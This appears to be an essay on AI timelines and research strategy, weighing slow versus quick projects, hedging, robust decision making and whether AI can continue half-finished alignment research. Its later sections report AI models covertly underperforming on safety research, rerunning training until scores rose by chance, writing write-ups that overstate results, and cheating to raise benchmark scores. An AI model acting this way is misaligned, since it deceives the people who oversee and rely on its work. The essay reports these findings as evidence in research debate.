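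Taylor and MacAskill tentatively favour aiming at 2045 for work on the quality of a future without a takeover. They think a takeover is less likely on longer timelines, because more people will have worked on preventing it and AI will probably improve more slowly once it automates research. They can't tell whether people will be better able to improve the future by then. Researchers would understand the problems better, but the AI safety community would probably have less influence over whoever builds the most advanced AI. Greenblatt calls this case for longer timelines the counterargument he is most sympathetic to, but he doubts both that a large share of the work should go to such problems and that effort on them achieves more on long timelines.

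### Ord's case for slow projects

Ord thinks the people working on transformative AI probably underrate projects that take five years or more to have an impact. His main example is a book, which he says needs about five years to be written, published and read widely enough to matter. He forecasts a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives first, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. He used to think there wasn't enough time to write another book after *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

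The 80% depends on both the forecast and how much more good the work does if AI arrives soon. On Greenblatt's odds, a five-year project keeps only 50% of its value, although he is forecasting an earlier milestone. If work does three times as much good when AI arrives within five years, then on Ord's own odds the book is worth 57% as much as an equally good project that could be finished at once (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 3 × 0.2)). Ord accepts that quick work is favoured because the field is neglected today, and that this sometimes matters more than the chance of being too late.

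Even 57% isn't a large reduction if the slow project is several times better than the alternative, as Ord thinks people's best options often are. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after they allow for AI timelines. One of his examples of slow work that grew is Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to give to effective charities, and which now has more than 10,000 members. Another is AI governance, a field that Allan Dafoe was still trying to found ten years ago and that now has hundreds of practitioners. Like Flexner's story about Maxwell, though, these are successes picked with hindsight.

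Ord had made a more general argument for the Global Priorities Project in 2014, when the median expert in a survey he cited expected roughly human-level AI around 2040. He thought specific research on such a distant danger might be worth less than a tenth as much as the same work done later, because researchers could easily choose the wrong problem or approach. Work on growth, or on finding a better direction, might be worth ten times as much if done early. He recommended more of that work for a decade and more research on specific risks afterwards. By that reasoning, anyone who now expects human-level AI within a few years should already be doing the specific research. Ord's current list of slow projects still includes founding fields and training students, which can be useful even if today's ideas about AI turn out to be wrong.

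If AI takes a long time to arrive, the world will also have changed by then. By 2035, Ord suggests, new companies might lead the field, China might make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment might have changed what voters want from AI policy. He therefore advises against relying too much on the people and companies now in charge. In an interview with Rob Wiblin in July 2026, he said that a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if AI were two years away but could be the most important project if it were ten.

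### One person's choice and everyone's

Ord also recommends hedging by preparing somewhat more for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because that is when people will be least ready. He thinks governments hedge too little, but he suspects that AI safety specialists may have gone beyond hedging and started to bet on early arrival.

In the two-project example, with equal leverage again, a funder could hedge by splitting the money:

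| Plan | Value if AI comes in years 2–8 | Value if AI comes later | Expected value, early forecast | Expected value, late forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| All on B | 0 | 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Half on each | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.15 |

The split is not the best plan under either forecast. It is worth 0.1 less than the better project under the early forecast and 0.25 less under the late one. Being unsure which forecast to trust doesn't justify the split either. If both forecasts seem equally likely to be right, A is worth 0.85 on average, B is worth 1 and the split is worth 0.925.

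Diminishing returns make it better to split the budget. Suppose that results grow with the square root of the money, so half the budget buys 71% of the results. An even split is then worth 0.99 under the early forecast and 1.63 under the late one, more than putting everything on either project. The best division would give A 64% of the money under the early forecast and 29% under the late one, but a funder who used the early division when the late forecast was correct would lose only about 6% of the possible value. A large funder with many projects can therefore tolerate being wrong about timelines much more easily than a researcher with one career.

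An individual usually gains from specialising, since half a PhD or half a book is worth very little. In the interview, Ord suggests that people specialise in different timelines so that the community as a whole covers the range, and he objects to blanket advice to do only work that produces results within a year or two. Delaney similarly suggests that people inside AI companies and in important government jobs should concentrate on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all believe the same forecast.

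This arrangement has its own drawbacks. Whichever timeline proves right, some of the work will have been aimed at the wrong date. Nobody is in charge of the whole portfolio, so it can easily become lopsided if everyone follows the same argument about leverage. Anyone who wants to fill a gap has to know what others are working on, and people disagree about that. Ord sees many more appeals for short-timeline work than for long-timeline work, but says the full mix is hard to know. In a review for the research group Rethink Priorities, Michael Dickens finds that much current safety work would be most useful if AI were more than 15 years away, and that non-technical work for short timelines is undervalued. As evidence, Dickens cites an estimate from LinkedIn data that AI governance has three times as many researchers as advocates.

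Both could be right, since Ord describes what people recommend and Dickens describes what they do. But neither has counted how much research is aimed at each timeline. The interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved towards work that should produce results sooner, so Dickens's description may also fit technical research less well than it used to.

A single project can also hedge if it produces something usable along the way. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that a broad range of timelines is plausible, and argues that developers need an "anytime" approach to safety that they can put in place if AI comes soon. Suppose project B delivers a quarter of its value after two years and the rest after eight. B is then worth 0.85 under the early forecast and 1.5 under the late one, which is more than A under both. But the team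 has to spend time making an early version work. If that lowered B's total value from 2 to 1.8, A would again be slightly better under the early forecast.

### Plans that do tolerably everywhere

Some planners try to avoid relying on forecasts. In robust decision making, a method from the research organisation RAND, analysts start with a plan, test it in many possible futures, and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then change the plan so that it does reasonably well in more of those futures, even if it is no longer the best plan for the most likely one.

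*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how RAND tested a southern California water agency's 25-year plan, which ignored climate change, in 200 simulated futures. In about 120 of them, the plan cost at least 20% more than the agency had expected. Costs were high only when three things happened together: less rain fell, less of it reached the underground reserves, and climate change affected imported water more than expected. If the agency kept the same first steps but checked every five years whether supply was falling behind, the number of expensive futures fell to about 30. The agency also chose to recycle and store more water from the start, which reduced the number to 25. Taking every measure RAND listed would have eliminated nearly all the expensive futures, but it would have been harder to carry out.

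In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach to AI, recommending investments worth making whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. These include the ability to test AI systems, technical expertise in government and, for research funders, better ways to measure what AI can do. They also want decision-makers to agree in advance on signs that would make them reconsider, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks. They warn against making the response automatic, because AI has already passed several thresholds that would once have seemed remarkable, and policy has not changed much as a result.

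Sarma and colleagues concede that many of these preparations may not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines. They also warn that if every precaution seems cheap compared with a catastrophe, almost any amount of spending can be justified, including money that could have gone to present problems. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests giving priority to preparations that help in many futures and those that protect cheaply against the worst ones, because a broad set of AI scenarios will probably yield a far longer list of useful preparations than governments can afford.

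*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) examines the philosophy behind robust decision making. People who use this method often judge a plan by its regret, which is how much worse it does in a given future than the best available plan would have. In the two-project example, A's largest regret is 1, if AI comes after year eight, and B's is also 1, if AI comes between years two and eight. Splitting the money between the projects lowers the largest regret to 0.5.

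A funder who minimised the largest regret would split the money even if AI had a 1% chance of arriving in years two to eight and a 99% chance of arriving later. The split would then be worth 1.49, compared with 1.98 for B. Ord seems to have this sort of problem in mind. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists, among common errors, choosing the plan with the least regret instead of the one with the most impact.

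Robust decision making is less extreme than considering only the worst case, because it looks for plans with small regret across a wide range of futures. But Mogensen and Thorstad suspect that counting futures implicitly assigns them probabilities that no one has defended. For example, a ten-year project that starts now would be ready in only one of Forethought's three scenarios. If an analyst adds scenarios for 2040 and 2050, the project is ready in three out of five and looks much more robust, even though no one has learned anything new about AI.

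They also worry that accepting any plan that does well enough in most futures could permit a plan even when another is better in every future. A funder can avoid this by first discarding any plan that is worse than another in every future. The method's lack of a track record is harder to fix. Mogensen and Thorstad noted in 2020 that it was too new for anyone to know whether it leads to better long-term decisions, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes its suitability for the most advanced AI as largely untested. The water agency had a computer model of rainfall, demand and costs, but nobody has a comparable model of how alignment research affects the chance of catastrophe.

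A funder can still use the most useful part of the method, which is asking what would have to be true for a choice to be wrong. For example, if there is a 15% chance of transformative AI within two years, and leverage is equal across dates, project B beats project A unless the chance within eight years is above 57.5%. People who disagree about the exact date may still agree on whether the chance is above 57.5%.

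## Is slow research worth starting if AI may soon take it over?

The comparison of projects A and B treats a project as worthless if transformative AI arrives before the work is complete. Vladimir Nesov disputes this in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025). He accepts that some alignment research would not become practical for decades if people had to do all of it. But he expects AI systems to take over much of the research, and somebody will have to tell them what to work on.

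An AI researcher is easiest to direct toward an idea that someone has already described clearly. Even a hopelessly incomplete research direction therefore gives people something to ask the AI to work on. Without one, they have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. The better people understand a direction, the better they can guide the AI's work on it and decide whether it deserves the effort. Nesov concludes that people should make as much partial progress as they can in the years or months before AI takes over the research. Unlike Ord's case for slow projects, this argument doesn't depend on any chance that AI will arrive late.

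Nesov is mainly thinking of agent foundations, because it has produced mathematics but nothing that developers use. He thinks the argument matters less for interpretability, or for AI control (ways to get useful work safely from an AI that might be misaligned), because both may be useful soon anyway. A commenter called Mis-Understandings adds that handing research over to an AI also requires a way to check its results and some idea of whether the approach can work at all.

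How much this changes a ranking depends on *h*, the share of its full value that a project keeps if AI arrives before people finish it. The early forecast gives a 20% chance that AI arrives before A is finished and a 70% chance that it arrives before B is, so:

Value of A = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × h × 1

Value of B = 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × h × 2

If *h* is zero, A is worth more than B, 0.8 to 0.6, as before. The two projects are worth the same when *h* is about 17%, and B is worth more above that. A project that people could never finish in time has only its handover value. If *h* is 10%, such a project would have to be worth 8.2 when complete to match A.

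*H* should include only the difference made by having humans start the work. It's close to zero if AI can't continue the work or could have started it just as well alone. Another commenter, Knight Lee, asked about simulating a whole human brain, where AI might have to do so much that the early human contribution would make little difference. So Nesov's argument is strongest if AI becomes good at continuing research while it is still poor at starting it.

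### What half an agenda is worth

The most detailed criticism came from a commenter, Charbel-Raphaël, who thinks short timelines make long-horizon research about ten times less useful. That corresponds to an *h* of 10%, which would leave A slightly ahead, at 0.82 to 0.74. Charbel-Raphaël agrees that a half-finished paper on decision theory is probably better than nothing for a future AI researcher. But time spent writing it can't be spent on testing existing models or on AI policy. Nesov doesn't compare slow research with these alternatives, so his title claims too much. He shows that slow research keeps some value on short timelines, but not that it keeps enough to come first.

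Charbel-Raphaël also worries that agent foundations may be heading in the wrong direction. If so, AIs that build on it in their own research could entrench its mistakes, and it might be better to give them less guidance, perhaps only good methods and ways to verify results. The danger depends on how readily an AI would abandon a framework that wasn't working.

The argument also doesn't help anyone choose among slow agendas, because it applies to all of them. As the commenter ChristianKl points out, people still have to tell good ideas from bad ones.

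Two critics suspect motivated reasoning, since the argument lets theorists believe their work still matters in the situation that seemed to make it pointless. One of them, Haiku, calls it "cope". A convenient argument can still be right, but someone who really expects an AI to take over their research should work differently, for example by writing down which approaches failed and what would count as a solution. A theorist who accepts the argument and changes nothing has probably accepted it because it is convenient.

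### Who would run it?

An unfinished agenda helps only if someone with access to a capable AI picks it up. Nikola Jurkovic, another commenter, thinks the leaders of AI companies will decide what their AI researchers work on, so an agenda those leaders don't respect probably won't be pursued. On this view, theorists should spend much of their time now building credibility and agreement about how their work would help. The commenter johnswentworth replied that company leaders will hardly matter, because several companies have models of similar quality, and if just one sells access, outside researchers can pursue whatever agenda they like.

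Lucas Teixeira and Thane Ruthenis weren't convinced. Teixeira expected companies to keep most of their computing power for their own research. Ruthenis thought they might stop selling their best models, or sell them only to large, wealthy customers. If progress was also speeding up, a model three months behind the best could be far less capable.

Access has so far gone more the way Ruthenis feared. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on research projects in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, but they couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in advanced AI research. OpenAI used an unreleased model for its largest set of mathematical results. According to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, an independent advisory group of mathematicians warned that this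 practice could create a two-tier system in which AI companies get ahead of everyone else.

Computing power looks like less of an obstacle, at least for theory. OpenAI's mathematical results each took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing time on average, which a small nonprofit could afford. Experimental work costs more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October, at list prices, and that the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 a day.

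Even with access, safety research may not finish before AI becomes dangerous, because AI may speed up its own development just as much. Suppose that when AI takes over the research, an alignment agenda still needs ten years of work at the human pace, and AI development needs five to reach a dangerous level. If AI makes both twenty times as fast, the agenda takes six months and the danger arrives in three. Teixeira makes this point about relative speed. Haiku thinks safety research would almost certainly fall behind even from an equal start, and favours regulation instead. But the example also gives a reason to start early. If people had already brought the agenda to within four years of completion, AI would finish it in about ten weeks, shortly before the danger arrived.

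The AI also has to do the work honestly. Kajus, another commenter, calls this the big "if" in the argument, and Haiku expects the AI to be untrustworthy. Some evidence now supports their concern. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* describes OpenAI's November 2026 report that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. Handing over research is therefore much safer when people can check the answer without trusting the AI that produced it.

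### Leaving the engineering until later

Jurkovic also suggests postponing engineering-heavy projects until AI makes engineering easy compared with other work. This is almost the opposite of the usual advice to start slow work early, but it fits with Nesov's argument if people work on ideas while they wait.

A newer AI model can save a lot of time. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

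Suppose a project needs six months of thinking and, with today's tools, twelve months of engineering. A model that comes out in six months will make the engineering 1.8 times as fast:

| Plan | Months of work | Months until finished |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering first | 15.3 | 15.3 |
| Wait six months, then do both | 12.7 | 18.7 |
| Thinking first | 12.7 | 12.7 |

Waiting for a better model saves effort but delays the result, because a team that starts now can switch to that model halfway through. Waiting makes sense only for people who have something else worth doing in the meantime. Doing the thinking first and leaving the engineering until the better model arrives saves both effort and time, provided the thinking doesn't depend on results from the engineering.

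Experiments often can't be put off until they become cheaper. If a virologist spends six months working out how to use a protein that turns out not to provoke an immune response, that theoretical work is wasted. Steinhardt advises beginning with quick steps that are likely to fail, which would mean testing the protein first, even if the test might be much cheaper next year. Jurkovic adds that engineering-heavy work might be especially good at showing other people what a research direction is for, which matters if company leaders have to approve it.

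AI is also making engineering easier, but not evenly across tasks. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. But the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A team that postpones a project should know which of its tasks are likely to get easier. It also needs a date to stop waiting, since it will always expect better tools the following year.

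### Problems that somebody had already posed

OpenAI's mathematics release is the best evidence that AI can take up questions people have left unanswered. The company gave its unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems and in October 2026 published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most of the results came from one fixed procedure, so the model apparently didn't need a specialist to guide it through each problem.

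The release includes a proposed solution to the free group factor problem, which dates from the 1940s. Mathematicians had not yet confirmed the solution when International Business Times published *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. People had stated the problem precisely, worked on it for decades without an answer, and left it in a form that an AI could use, which is close to what Nesov describes.

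The release is less informative about the odds that AI will solve any particular problem. There is about one family of results for every eleven problems, but OpenAI published only what it judged significant, and a family can contain several results. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants the company to list the problems its model failed to solve. Such a list would help researchers decide which questions to keep working on themselves.

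Checking was easier than it would be in most fields. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Some of the others had mistakes. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen more.

A correct proof can still be of little use. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his area and found only seven relevant. Another mathematician said a colleague couldn't understand the paper on one of their favourite problems. An unreadable proof may be only a nuisance to a pure mathematician, but an engineer can't safely build on an alignment theorem that nobody understands.

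People may not have posed all the questions. Several mathematicians found some of them so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they suspected the model had come up with them. OpenAI didn't respond when Scientific American asked, and it hasn't published its prompts. If the mathematicians are right, AI may already be able to pose some good questions in mathematics, and a human head start there will soon be worth less.

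### Research projects without a known answer

AI has done much worse when it has had to invent a method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to devise a new way to train AI. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. Epoch compared their results with those of a recent human-invented technique that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

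OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after Epoch accounted for how much Sol's method slowed training. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 made no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their write-ups made the work look more original and successful than it was.

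This test had a measurable goal with a clear numerical score, but that wasn't enough. A training score varies by luck, so an agent can get a better one just by trying again, whereas Lean won't accept a false proof however many times the agent tries. Epoch's staff could catch the problem only by checking each result, which takes much of the time that handing over the work should save.

Another part of the experiment is a bigger problem for Nesov's view. Epoch also tried models that already knew the human technique, and gave Fable 5 the original paper. None of them matched the paper's score. If an AI can't fully reproduce a finished research project even with instructions, it may not get far with a half-finished one. But this obstacle may not last, since Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have.

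Kirgis and colleagues tested open-ended research more directly. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and one about detecting when new data differ from the data a model expects. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each project, plus separate funds for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the agent's results from 1 to 6, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

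The agents did all the engineering and began well, with hypotheses much like the authors' own early ideas. But they rejected the most ambitious hypotheses within about ten hours, after weak tests on small or artificial datasets. When AI reviewers pointed out serious faults, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Both agents stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of the projects, it mostly went wrong in the same ways, although it spent its whole budget in two days.

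Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the study's leaders were already known to doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. These problems are unlikely to explain the gap between a score of 1 and an acceptance, but they limit how far the result applies to other research.

The agents' behaviour makes both sides of the argument about frameworks look more plausible. An AI that gives up on a good idea after one poor experiment needs guidance on which ideas deserve persistence and what a fair test would be, and people can learn that only by working on the problem. But an AI that keeps patching a failing project might do the same with a mistaken theory it had inherited. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test either possibility, because they gave the agents questions without hinting at promising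 approaches.

There is some direct evidence that human hints help AI agents do research. *AI Agents Beat Humans on Weak-to-Strong Research* summarises an experiment in which agents worked on the alignment problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The agents closed 97% of the gap between poor and ideal supervision, compared with 23% for the best method that people had tuned. Without hints, they tended to settle on the same few ideas, but when each of nine agents received a vague direction, such as combining two existing approaches, they explored eleven families of methods. The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked for scoring, and they sometimes cheated to raise their score.

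Those hints were a phrase long, though, which makes it less clear what years of work on a theory would add. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) studied agents that choose their own questions and found that the one or two sentences setting the area changed the kind of research they did. AI reviewers rated the resulting papers low on novelty, and the study concludes that such agents most need to improve at posing questions that matter. If a sentence is enough to choose the subject, years of human work must produce a better question within it to be worthwhile.

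### Which part to do now

Most slow agendas contain both kinds of work. For logical induction, Garrabrant and colleagues first had to decide what a good method of assigning probabilities to unproved statements should do. They then had to find such a method and prove that it met the requirement. An AI like OpenAI's might now do the second step, and a computer could check the proof, but not whether the requirement was the right one for making AI safe.

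This suggests dividing slow research roughly as follows:

| Work | How people could check an answer | What to do before AI can take over |
|---|---|---|
| Theorems about reasoning under uncertainty | Computer-checked proof | State precisely what a good method must do |
| Embedded agency | No agreed test | Work out what a solution would look like |
| Supervising strong models with weak ones | Score on tasks with known answers | Build tests that agents can't cheat |
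| Fully explaining a neural network | Partly, by predicting what the network will do | Agree on what counts as an explanation |
| Human ageing | Decades of observation | Collect the data |

The theorems are the easiest to hand over to AI, so a theorist who expects capable AI soon has less reason to spend two years proving one. Embedded agency is the hardest to hand over, because people still can't state precisely what they want. Human work on it could also make the most difference, and a mistake there would be the hardest to notice, so Nesov's case and Charbel-Raphaël's objection are both strongest for embedded agency.

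Ageing research is different because even a very capable AI can't make people grow old faster. A commenter called avturchin points out that the more long-term data people collect now, the easier it will be for AI to continue the work. The same is true of the twenty-year study of nurses, because if AI learns to analyse such studies in 2035, it will still need blood samples taken in 2026.
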